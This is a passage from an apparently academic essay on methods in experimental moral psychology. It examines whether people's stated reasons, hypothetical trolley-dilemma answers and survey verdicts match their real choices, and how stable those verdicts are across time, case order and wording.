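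People may also have a reason that doesn't fit the question. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were more often dumbfounded when they justified their judgement of a harmless but offensive act than when the act was harmful. But they were significantly less likely to be dumbfounded when justifying their judgement of the *person* who did the harmless act. Someone who can't say what was wrong with an act may be able to say clearly what it reveals about whoever did it. If researchers ask her only whether the act was wrong, she will seem to have no reason.

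### Principles people can't state and positions they never took

Even when people do give reasons, these may not be what produced their verdicts. In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tested this by giving people pairs of cases that differed in one respect and asking those who judged the two cases differently to explain why. The researchers studied three principles: that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act, that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it.

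People's verdicts followed all three principles, but many people couldn't adequately explain their verdicts. About 80% could when the cases differed in whether someone acted or failed to act, about 60% when they differed in physical contact, and only about a third when they differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Many researchers use this last distinction to explain why people will flip the switch but won't push the man. A researcher who relied on stated reasons would conclude that the distinction hardly matters to most people.

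Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg went further in 2012 and got people to defend opinions they had just rejected. They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper questionnaire on a clipboard, with statements to rate about moral principles and current controversies. While participants filled it in, the researchers used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements they had already rated. The participants' marks stayed where they were, so someone who had agreed with a statement now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

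Participants failed to notice most of the reversals, an effect researchers call choice blindness, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The reasons they gave can't have produced their original verdicts, because those reasons supported the opposite verdicts. A fluent and sincere explanation is therefore poor evidence of how someone arrived at an answer.

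But this isn't a good argument for going back to bare ratings. If someone will defend the opposite view a few minutes later, it is doubtful that her first rating expressed a settled opinion, and nobody would have had reason to doubt it without the follow-up question. The experiment also doesn't show how often people invent reasons when nobody has tampered with their answers, since people can normally trust a form in their own handwriting.

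### Two things a reason can do

Researchers seem to face a dilemma because verdicts are ambiguous without reasons, but people who are asked for reasons may make something up. There are at least two ways to make the dilemma less severe.

One purpose of collecting verdicts alone is to find out which reasons influence people without asking them. In *Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory*, Koralus and Alfano (2016) argue that people can respond to reasons they cannot state. They compare this to the way native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. In their first experiment, they gave 812 people recruited online a version of the Crying Baby case. The mother could keep her hand over the baby's mouth or remove it, and the text listed considerations for and against each option. Some participants chose which option was morally obligatory,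 and others chose which was morally impermissible.

If the mother has only two options, saying that she must keep her hand over her child's mouth means that she mustn't remove it. But 73.8% of people judged keeping it there to be obligatory, and only 53.2% judged removing it to be impermissible. Koralus and Alfano attribute the gap to people considering mainly the reasons that directly answered the question they were asked. The first question was directly answered by a strong reason to keep the hand there, that it would save the townspeople, and the second by a strong reason not to, that she would smother her own child. A simple gut reaction to the smothering should have produced the same result both times. The gap remained, at 70% and 57.2%, when they moved the emotional language from one option to the other.

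This method avoids invented explanations. It shows that some people's verdicts depended on which reasons the question brought to mind, but it doesn't identify those people.

The other way is for researchers to be clearer about what they want to know. "Why did you say that?" can be a question about what led someone to her verdict, or about what she thinks justifies it. Suppose a teacher reads the first page of an essay, decides that it deserves a C, and only then finds the faults she lists at the bottom. Her list doesn't explain how she arrived at the grade, but the student can check it against the essay, and if the faults aren't there, the teacher ought to raise the grade. A reason that someone thinks of afterwards can still be a good one, and she can use it to defend her verdict.

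For justification, it matters whether a respondent would change her verdict if her reason no longer applied. Researchers can test this by asking for a verdict and a reason, then changing the case to remove that reason. If she condemned the framing because she feared it would be discovered, for example, they can specify that the secret is safe. If she now accepts the framing, her verdict depended at least partly on that reason. If she still condemns it, either she had a further reason or the first one played no part in her verdict, and the researcher can ask again. The test is imperfect because some people may keep their verdict just to look consistent, but it is more informative than a rating alone or a single "why?".

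### When the reasons matter

For some purposes, researchers don't need reasons. Someone who wants to know how many people would call the framing wrong, if asked in exactly those words, only has to count the answers. Researchers can also find out whether a detail affects verdicts without asking for reasons. If they randomly assign participants to read either that the man is innocent or that he is guilty, people with different outlooks will be spread about evenly across the two groups, and any sizeable difference in ratings is probably due to the detail. For a psychologist studying means and side effects, people's own explanations could even be misleading. Kauppinen says that nothing in his argument counts against experimental psychology.

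Reasons matter much more when someone wants to extend the verdicts to new cases, as the two invented groups at the start of this section show. The same is true when a machine learns from verdicts alone, because it has to infer what they were based on. Reasons also matter for Doris and Plakias, whose argument depends on what each student thought was at stake, including whether she objected on moral grounds at all. Yan's complaint is about this last point.

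Philosophers who use verdicts to test moral theories need the reasons most. A common objection to utilitarianism is that it would permit framing an innocent man to save lives, which most people find wrong. In the second invented group, 30 of the 70 objectors feared that the framing would be discovered, so they were weighing the consequences, as a utilitarian would. Without their reasons, a philosopher might count all 70 as evidence against the theory.

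## Whether hypothetical answers match real choices

A respondent can have a good reason for her verdict and still not act on it. Yan complains that survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them. Researchers can test how much this matters by attaching consequences to some of the answers. They can't risk anyone's life, so they have used electric shocks, small sums of money and charity meals.

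The experiments test whether a group does what it says it would do and, separately, whether the people who favour a sacrifice in a vignette are the ones who carry it out. Suppose that 50 of 100 people say they would redirect a shock from several victims to one, and that 50 of the 100 later do it. The totals match, but if only 25 of the 50 who did it had said they would, the survey predicted who would act no better than a coin toss. Suppose instead that all 50 who said yes redirect the shock, along with 20 who said no. The totals now differ by 20, but a researcher could have used the answers to predict 80 of the 100 choices correctly.

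### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues compared real and imaginary versions of "Pain versus Gain", a task in which participants chose between money for themselves and sparing another person electric shocks. They also asked a separate group to predict how future participants would behave. The researchers thought this group would expect people to be more careful about harming others when the harm was real. They themselves expected people to be less careful, because real money is harder to turn down than imaginary money.

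In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford summarise an experiment in which participants said they would sacrifice more money to spare others from mild shocks than they actually sacrificed when the shocks were real. As a possible explanation, they cite George Loewenstein's "hot-cold empathy gap", in which calm people don't fully appreciate how strong feelings will change what they want.

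The shocks don't save anyone, and the only reason to accept them is the money, so this isn't a sacrificial dilemma. The result is mainly about temptation, which a questionnaire can't create. An official in the Magistrate case might also be tempted if he feared that the mob would come for him next. A student who says he was wrong to frame someone may overestimate how well she would resist in his place. But the survey asked her whether he had done the right thing, and she could be correct about that even if she is wrong about how she would act.

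### Meals and mice

In 2014, Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford ran a sacrificial dilemma with real consequences for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child instead of five lost a meal that the researchers had already allocated to them. Among British participants, 91% of those given an imaginary version predicted that they would click, and 80% of those facing the real decision did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%.

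The best-known experiment of this kind had the opposite result. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, invited students at Ghent University in Belgium to a lab, one at a time. An electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one with a single mouse and the other with five. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter had already told students that the study wasn't about obedience, because many were likely to know of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people obeyed orders to give shocks. The machine never delivered a shock, but students learned this only afterwards.

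Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. The other 83 students read a description of the same situation and answered the question "Would you press the button?" Of these, 34% said no.

| Task | Said they would switch | Did switch |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |

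Real stakes made people less willing to take a meal from one child and more willing to shock one mouse, so researchers can't correct survey answers by adding or subtracting a standard amount. In the meals experiment, real stakes also widened the gap between British and Chinese participants from 18 percentage points to 31, so a survey alone would have understated how differently the two groups acted.

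Colman and his co-authors point out that one experiment harmed people and the other harmed animals, and that people have different preferences about redistributing pain than about redistributing money. Bostyn and his colleagues think the difference between mice and people matters less, citing research suggesting that people treat animals much as they treat human out-groups. In a later reply to critics, the Ghent researchers suggested another explanation. The orphanage gained whatever participants did, because the children would never have had the meals without the experiment. The loss also took place weeks later on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room. These explanations are all plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

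The mouse dilemma may also not have seemed entirely real to the students. Colman and colleagues suspect that those who had heard of Milgram didn't believe in the shocks. The students' own estimates partly support this. On average, they had been 55% sure that the mice would not be shocked. But only 12 said they had been completely certain, and most had felt very uncomfortable, with an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results. A student who thinks there is roughly an even chance of hurting an animal has far more reason to care about her answer than one who is filling in a form, though hers is still not quite a real choice.

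### Virtual trolleys

Researchers can use virtual reality to stage a trolley dilemma with human victims. A participant sees the trolley and the workers around her and has to act before it reaches them. According to Bostyn and colleagues, studies by Indrajeet Patil and colleagues in 2014 and Kathryn Francis and colleagues in 2016 found more utilitarian responses in virtual reality than in written versions of the dilemmas. Participants in the mouse experiment also gave more utilitarian responses when they faced the dilemma than when they read about it.

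Both results are hard to explain with Joshua Greene's influential theory that people refuse to sacrifice someone because of a quick emotional reaction, and accept the sacrifice when slower reasoning overrides it. On this theory, a lifelike dilemma should provoke more emotion and therefore more refusals, but people refused less often. A defender of the theory could reply that seeing five victims is also upsetting, and that this emotion may favour saving them.

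Virtual reality is a poor substitute for a real choice. A participant who pushes a virtual man off a footbridge knows that nobody is in danger, just as a reader of the written case does, even though the scene is more vivid. She may also act as she would in a video game, where players often kill characters just to see what happens. When researchers find that people act differently in a headset, they learn that presentation affects responses, but they still don't know how the same people would act on a real bridge.

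### Predicting who would press

The mouse study became controversial because students' ratings of hypothetical dilemmas did not significantly predict their real choices. Before choosing, all the students had rated how morally appropriate it would be to harm one person to save more in ten sacrificial dilemmas. Those who later went to the lab did this one to two weeks beforehand. In the imaginary version, students who had given higher ratings were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection). In the real version, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Bostyn and his colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

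The ratings did predict other things about the real choice. Students who had found the sacrifices more appropriate doubted their decision less, felt less uncomfortable and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner. So the questionnaire had measured something about the students that was still present when they stood in front of the cages, even if it didn't determine whether they pressed the button.

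Students who scored higher on a psychopathy scale gave more utilitarian answers on the questionnaire, as earlier studies had found, and so did students who enjoyed demanding thinking. Neither trait predicted who would shock the single mouse. Psychologists have used the link with psychopathy to argue that utilitarian responses often come from indifference to the victim. Bostyn and his colleagues think the students who pressed the button did so out of concern for the greater good. Their evidence is suggestive, but the lack of a detectable link with psychopathy doesn't establish why the students pressed it.

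In 2019, the journal printed several commentaries on the study. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another don't show that the two links differ. Researchers have to compare the links directly, and when Evans and Brandt did so, the difference was not significant.

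The Ghent researchers accepted the point but replied that the test was too weak to support a firm conclusion. With 275 students, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The two sides also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. Evans and Brandt's factor of 3.47 favoured no difference, while the Ghent researchers' factor of 5.11 favoured a difference in the direction they expected. The Ghent researchers acknowledged that neither factor was strong enough to resolve the question.

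The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio of 1.35. That range includes 1, so there may be no connection between questionnaire answers and pressing the button. But it also includes 2.14, the odds ratio for the imaginary version, so the connection may be just as strong in real life. The range is wide partly because only about 30 of the 192 students left the button unpressed, which makes it hard to find out what distinguishes those who refuse.

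Plunkett and Greene thought the Ghent researchers had overlooked evidence in their own data. The questionnaire had also asked students how appropriate it was *not* to make each sacrifice. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to see which option each student preferred, and the difference predicted the real choice, though only marginally. Researchers who had predicted the direction in advance could call the result significant. The Ghent researchers objected that subtraction discards information, because a student who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as one who finds both appalling. That is true, but the two students may be equally hard to predict, since neither has a preference. The more serious problem is that a marginal result is weak evidence when researchers choose the measure after seeing the data.

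Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley dilemmas were never meant to predict what individuals would do. Researchers mostly use them to study what goes on within people, for instance why the same person will flip a switch but won't push a man. A set of dilemmas could detect the effect of a change in the story well even if it ranked respondents poorly. The Ghent researchers replied that they had also studied the effect of a change, from an imaginary mouse to a real one. This is a fair answer for the group percentages, but it doesn't defend the claim about prediction.

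Perhaps the most important objection came from Colman and his co-authors, who pointed out that the study compared students' moral judgements about one set of cases with their behaviour in another, without asking them whether shocking the mouse was right. Most of the ten dilemmas involved killing someone in a fairly hands-on way. A student could consistently believe that it is wrong to kill one person to save five and that it is fine to give one mouse a painful shock to spare five others. If she pressed the button, she would seem to have abandoned her principles under pressure, even though she had followed them.

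### Shocks to people

Bostyn and a larger group of colleagues then replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Participants first answered ordinary written dilemmas. Two weeks later they came to a lab where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three were about to receive a painful but safe shock, and the participant could let this happen or redirect the shock to the third person. The three were confederates, meaning they worked with the researchers, but the shocks still hurt them.

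This time, the earlier answers did predict what people did, and the paper describes the prediction as moderate. Bostyn's essay for a general audience, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest" and compares people's answers to a rough sketch of their choices. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because psychologists often call a correlation moderate when it still leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. The result corrects the impression from the mouse study that written answers are useless for predicting behaviour.

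The researchers also varied how close the participant had to come to the person she sacrificed. In the up-close version that Bostyn describes, she had to walk over, look the person in the eye and press a button on their shoulder. Proximity did not significantly affect what people chose. This is surprising because, in decades of surveys, people have approved of flipping a switch and condemned pushing a man.

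Gold, Pulford and Colman had found something similar in 2015 with the Ugandan meals. Participants clicked a switch in one version, while in another, modelled on the footbridge case, they had to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the sacrifice permissible in the switch version, but the number who actually made it didn't differ significantly. Colman and his co-authors warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Pressing a shoulder or dragging a photograph is also very different from pushing someone to his death. Still, the two experiments together give some reason to think that one of the best-established effects in trolley surveys reflects what people call permissible more than what they do.

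After the first choice, participants watched the confederates receive the shocks. The experimenter then presented the same dilemma again, with the same people in the same roles. About a third of participants switched their choice, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. If the single person had been shocked the first time, they chose to have the pair shocked the second time.

Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about the second. This can be true even though two-thirds of people chose the same thing twice, because a high rate of repetition can simply mean that one option is popular. For example, if 79% of people (an invented figure) redirected the shock each time, and their first choice had no bearing on their second, about 17% (0.79 × 0.21) would redirect only the first shock and another 17% only the second. About a third of people would then switch by chance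 alone, and the other two-thirds would repeat their choice.

Participants gave more varied reasons than the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" cover. Some gave the standard reasons, such as that it is better for one person to suffer than two. Others thought that it is worse to suffer alone, and one remarked that the two people sitting together "have each other". Someone with this view might leave the shock where it was, and a researcher who saw only that choice would probably conclude that she was following a rule against doing harm. Another participant thought that fate had decided who sat where and didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. Researchers who observe real choices still need to find out people's reasons, because a choice is as ambiguous as a rating on a scale.

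### A dollar, four years later

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, the economist David Dickinson (2026) tested whether hypothetical answers predicted real choices after a much longer gap. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas in an online study four or five years before. He gave each person a $1 bonus and showed them pictures of trolley tracks with bags of money in place of people. Each bag was another participant's bonus, which that participant would lose if the trolley ran over it. Participants made 15 choices with different numbers of bags on the two tracks, knowing that one scenario would be selected at random and carried out.

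Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they always chose to destroy fewer bags. Those who had met the same standard in the hypothetical dilemmas years earlier were 13 percentage points more likely to meet it this time, after he adjusted for age, sex and several other characteristics. People who had once left the lever alone when pulling it would have done less damage were 18 points more likely to do so again, although this estimate was less precise.

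The results are weaker for scenarios that required a real sacrifice. Some of the 15 scenarios had an empty track, and a person who refuses to divert a trolley onto an empty track may be confused, careless or spiteful, but she faces no conflict between moral principles. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with bags on both tracks, the advantage for earlier utilitarians fell to 7 points. That difference was not significant in the usual two-sided test and only marginally significant in the one-sided test he had preregistered. Much of the consistency he found could therefore come from a tendency to choose the obviously better outcome rather than from a view about whether one person may suffer for the sake of several.

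A dollar is also a small loss, and most participants were willing to destroy one bonus to save more. Among those with darker personalities (more psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic), 90% made the utilitarian choice in every scenario with bags on both tracks, compared with 83% of the rest. As with the mice, this leaves little disagreement to predict. But Dickinson's study has a major advantage over the others, because people who answered a questionnaire in 2021 are unlikely to have remembered it in detail and tried to act consistently with it years later.

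His findings on personality resemble those of the mouse study. The darker traits predicted more immoral choices in the hypothetical dilemmas, but not when money was at stake. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people resist an obvious but wrong answer, predicted both kinds of choice, though not always in the same direction. High scorers were less likely than others to be consistently utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas and more likely to be so with real money. Survey data on who gives utilitarian answers may therefore be a poor guide to who makes utilitarian choices.

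### Why one real choice is a noisy measure

When answers predict behaviour badly, the problem may be the measure of behaviour, which is often less reliable than the questionnaire. The students in the mouse study rated ten dilemmas on a five-point scale, so a careless answer to one hardly affected the average. In the lab, each student made only one choice, with 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button. Someone who usually favours the greater good might have frozen, misheard the instructions or felt sorry for the mouse that was on its own.

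Statisticians have a formula for the effect of such noise on a correlation. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one falls as the other rises). Reliability also runs from 0 to 1, and here it can be read as the correlation researchers would get if they measured the same people twice in equivalent ways. Then:

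observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the choice)

The true *r* is the correlation researchers would find if the questionnaire and the single choice had no measurement error. Suppose it is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the single choice. These values are illustrative, although the ten dilemmas in the mouse study did score 0.86 on a common index of reliability. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.4 gives 0.32, whose square root is about 0.57. The observed correlation is therefore 0.5 × 0.57, or about 0.28.

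If half of a sample favours the sacrifice in a vignette and half of the same sample makes it in the lab, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of those who favoured it go through with it, compared with 25% of the others. With a correlation of 0.28, the figures are 64% and 36%. The second result looks much weaker only because the measurements are worse.

Observing several choices from each person gives a more reliable measure than observing one. If each choice has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six equivalent choices has a reliability of 0.8, and the expected correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.4. Dickinson collected 15 choices from each person, which should have helped. But his main test recorded only whether someone had met a standard every time, so a person who failed once counted the same as a person who never met it.

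A moral choice is also harder to repeat than a questionnaire item. In the electric shock experiment, someone had already been hurt by the time participants chose again, and many of them thought this changed what was fair. The formula would count their switching as noise. But a participant who says "it's the others' turn" is following a principle about sharing burdens, which requires her to give different answers to what looks to the researcher like the same question.

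Researchers can misuse the formula to excuse a weak result. If a researcher finds a correlation of only 0.1, she can claim that the true value is 0.35 by assuming that the choice had a reliability of 0.1. Nobody could refute her without an independent estimate of that reliability, which a study with a single choice can't provide. The formula shows only that a weak correlation with one button press is compatible with a fairly strong connection between what people think and what they tend to do.

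### Does a moral judgement have to predict action?

No experiment can settle whether a moral judgement has to show up in action. Suppose that researchers removed all the noise from their measurements and found that many people act against the verdicts they give in surveys. This would be a problem for the surveys if moral judgements have to show up in action. Otherwise, the surveys might be measuring moral judgement perfectly well, and the finding might show that many people don't act on their judgements.

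Internalists, whose view Nichols tested with his story about the psychopath, hold that sincere moral judgement is connected to motivation, but they disagree about how strong the connection is. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse course. If he is right, a participant who condemns hurting people for money and then takes the money either never believed what she said or stopped believing it when she was offered the money. Her behaviour would then be better evidence than her survey answer of what she thought when she chose.

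Most internalists claim only that a sincere moral judgement brings *some* motivation, which fear, greed or habit can outweigh. Most people find it hard to accept that such a judgement always decides what someone does, because they know what it is like to do something while thinking that they shouldn't, which philosophers call weakness of will. A man who lies to his wife about where he has been, and feels sick about it all evening, still thinks lying is wrong, since he would otherwise have no reason to feel sick.

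On this weaker version, researchers should expect people who act against their judgement to show reluctance, discomfort or regret, so they should look at more than the final choice. The mouse study fits this fairly well. Students who had disapproved more of the written sacrifices were more uncomfortable and more doubtful in the lab, even though their ratings didn't reliably predict what they would do. But this result doesn't favour internalism over its critics' view, because the critics can explain the same pattern. They think that judging an act wrong and caring about it are separate but usually go together in decent people, as the students in Ghent presumably were.

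Weakness of will also explains some of the mismatches better than others. It fits FeldmanHall's experiment, where people had a selfish reason to do what they had said they wouldn't, but not the mouse study, where students gained nothing by shocking one mouse instead of five. If some of those students would have said no on paper, a more natural explanation is that they changed their minds when they saw the animals. Whether that change was for the better is a moral question. A student in front of the cages can see what is at stake, but she also has a timer running and an experimenter behind her. Someone reading at home has more time to think but sees less of what is at stake.

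The wording of the question matters here too. A student who predicts that she won't press the button and then presses it has made a false prediction, but if she only said that pressing it would be wrong, her behaviour can't falsify her answer in the same way. If researchers ask whether pressing is *permissible*, a yes hardly predicts anything about what she will do. Most people who agree that it is permissible to give away half their salary will never do it. Only people who call an act impermissible have committed themselves to a particular choice. A low correlation between permissibility ratings and actions is therefore partly to be expected, even if people act consistently with their judgements.

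For Gaita, living by what one says also includes how one responds after failing to. A participant who takes the money and never thinks of it again differs from one who takes it, is ashamed, and tells the victim so, but a one-hour experiment would record the same choice for both. Laboratory behaviour therefore does not provide the measure of seriousness that questionnaires lack.

Some psychologists defended trolley surveys after the mouse study by pointing out that hardly anyone has to decide whom to sacrifice, but everyone judges people who make hard decisions. We do it when we vote, serve on juries, choose friends and decide whom to trust. The Ghent researchers agreed that such judgements are worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour, but thought sacrificial choices are more common than these psychologists suggested. A white lie, for example, does a small wrong for the sake of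 a greater good.

This is a good defence of the Magistrate study in particular. Its respondents may well have to decide what they think of a government that has punished the wrong man, though they will probably never have to calm a mob themselves. Their verdict on the officials is a third-party judgement, so a better test of it would be whether they judge real officials the way they judge imaginary ones, rather than whether they would frame somebody themselves.

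Researchers have compared survey results with real votes and hiring decisions, but only for whole groups. Gold, Pulford and Colman tested moral judgement more directly in a 2014 experiment. The victims in their dilemma were quiz participants who stood to lose their winnings, and the researchers collected moral judgements of the dilemma both as a written story and as a real event. The judgements differed, although nobody in either condition was asked to predict their own behaviour. So even researchers who study only how people judge others can't assume that people will judge a real case as they judge a written one.

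## How stable the answers are and what comparing versions shows

Researchers can't learn much about what someone thinks from a survey answer if she would answer the same question differently next week. They can check this by asking her again, and they can also check whether her answer depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as which case she read first.

### Asking again a week later

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants said yes or no to the sacrifice in five dilemmas. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which Helzer and colleagues considered highly consistent.

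In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) looked at answers to individual dilemmas. Their 288 participants, nearly all British, read six cases in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). They answered again six to eight days later, after the researchers had renamed the characters so that fewer people would remember the cases.

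On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a case, typically by almost two points. Some only went from 6 to 7, but 14% crossed the midpoint, favouring the sacrifice one week and opposing it the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the scale. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

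The correlation between the two ratings of a case was also 0.66 on average, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say they replicated the earlier result. But an average of five answers should be steadier than a single one, so the individual ratings did rather better than the matching figures suggest, perhaps because a seven-point scale records more than a yes or no. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate, though this is only a convention.

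The share of reversals can also be misleading. People may give the same answer twice because it is a popular one, as with the repeated electric shocks. In the British study, a transplant case had the fewest reversals (8%, against 10% for the footbridge) but a lower correlation than the footbridge (0.61 against 0.72).

Sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusual in this respect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar correlations in earlier research on other moral questionnaires. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that verdicts on dilemmas were about as stable as agreement with general moral statements. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* describes later repeated tests on questions about who should receive a kidney.

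It is reasonable to change a verdict after thinking of a good reason, and one would expect a verdict changed that way to last. To test whether this explained the reversals, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked their participants a third time, and 241 gave usable answers. But those who had reversed a verdict in the second week were more likely than others to reverse it again in the third (odds ratio 4.94). About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a case after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. This last figure is only a rough guide, because people don't always know why they changed an answer.

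One plausible explanation is that many respondents feel torn. Knobe suggests that individuals are often drawn to both answers, in which case small things could tip the same person one way one day and the other way a week later. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes people see as moral tend to survive direct challenges. A verdict that reverses within a week without being challenged doesn't look like such an attitude. It is hard to see how the respondent could stand behind it in Gaita's sense, although she may have firm convictions about killing and be unsure only how they apply to this case.

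### Which case comes first

Two of the best-known studies of order effects compared philosophers with other people. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases influenced both groups about equally. Critics could say that the philosophers had answered carelessly or had no settled view of the cases, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second study.

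*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other, in random order. In the other case, someone either pushed a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar or dropped a person into its path through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"), with 4 as neutral.

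Flipping the switch looked worse to people who had read the push case first. They rated it 4.2 on average, compared with 3.2 among those who read the switch case first. Reading the switch case first made the push look only slightly better, lowering its average rating from 5.5 to 5.2. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two cases. When the switch came first, 24% gave both acts the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first.

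The order effects were no smaller among the philosophers. They were also no smaller among participants who had to wait 15 seconds and consider other versions of the case before answering, although these participants took about twice as long as the rest. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues, or said they had held a stable opinion before the study, were just as susceptible. But these subgroups were fairly small, so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

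Order may also affect which principles people accept. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who read the other case first. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, not a significant difference. The evidence that order changes people's principles is therefore mixed, though there is good evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

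Being influenced by the order of the cases isn't always a mistake. Someone who has just refused to push the hiker may notice for the first time that the man on the side track also dies so that others can live. If she then judges flipping the switch more harshly, she has learned something. This is a reasonable defence of a student who is new to the cases, but a professor of ethics is unlikely to have first noticed the point while answering a questionnaire. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such influences, points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant is part of a moral theory, though a very wide range of theories would agree that some factors are irrelevant.

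### Saved or killed

Wording can also change verdicts even when the facts stay the same. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original study, 72% of people chose the first programme. When the researchers instead wrote that "400 people will die" under that programme, only 22% chose it.

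The wording affects philosophers too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers similar problems, and 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. One defence of these answers is that "200 people will be saved" can mean *at least* 200, which would make the sure option better than it appears. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then respond to the same wording in the same way wherever it appears. However, the wording had less influence in the second problem participants read, apparently because the first was still affecting them.

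*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 109 articles on this kind of framing, with 49,564 participants. When different people read the two wordings, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, or half a standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If it is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the average ratings for the two wordings differ by 0.75 points.

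This is probably an overestimate, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The analysis included suspiciously few small studies with weak results, and after McDonald and colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.22. Roughly 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or a variation of it, so the findings apply more to choices between rescue programmes than to judgements about whether it is wrong to frame an innocent man.

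Other kinds of framing have less consistent effects. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man on a pier could draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. The question mentioned either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's answers but not philosophers', while the framing of a version of the disease problem affected both groups. One of the five effects appeared in neither group, and Horvath and Wiegmann think it probably doesn't exist.

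They conclude that philosophers have an advantage in the shark case. But, as with the mouse study, a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Across all five cases, the difference between philosophers and laypeople was not significant.

### How much instability is too much

Random changes of mind cause different problems from the effects of order or wording. If everyone had a settled view of a case but accidentally reported the opposite 7.6% of the time, about 14% of people would give different answers in two sessions (2 × 0.076 × 0.924). This matches the share of reversals in the British study.

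This noise is tolerable for a researcher who only wants to know how a large group divides. If 80% of people really favour a sacrifice, the survey will show about 75%, because more people slip from the larger side to the smaller than the other way round. A true gap of 20 percentage points between two groups would shrink to about 17. A larger sample can still detect these reduced differences.

Unstable answers are a more serious problem for researchers who want to classify individuals. Some have used a single dilemma to decide whether a participant is a utilitarian. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later, which they consider unacceptable. If half of the people in an evenly divided sample changed sides, a person's first answer would predict their second no better than chance, so it would be useless for classifying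 them. Researchers can get a steadier measure by using more dilemmas.

A larger sample doesn't remove the effects of order and wording, because they shift many people's answers in the same direction. These effects matter more when the average rating is close to the point where the researcher would draw a different conclusion. The push case averaged 5.5 or 5.2, depending on the order, and both figures are clearly on the bad side of the scale. The switch case averaged 3.2 or 4.2, so order alone moved it from mildly good to slightly bad. A researcher can't use these results to say whether academics approve of flipping the switch, because the answer depends on what the academics read first.

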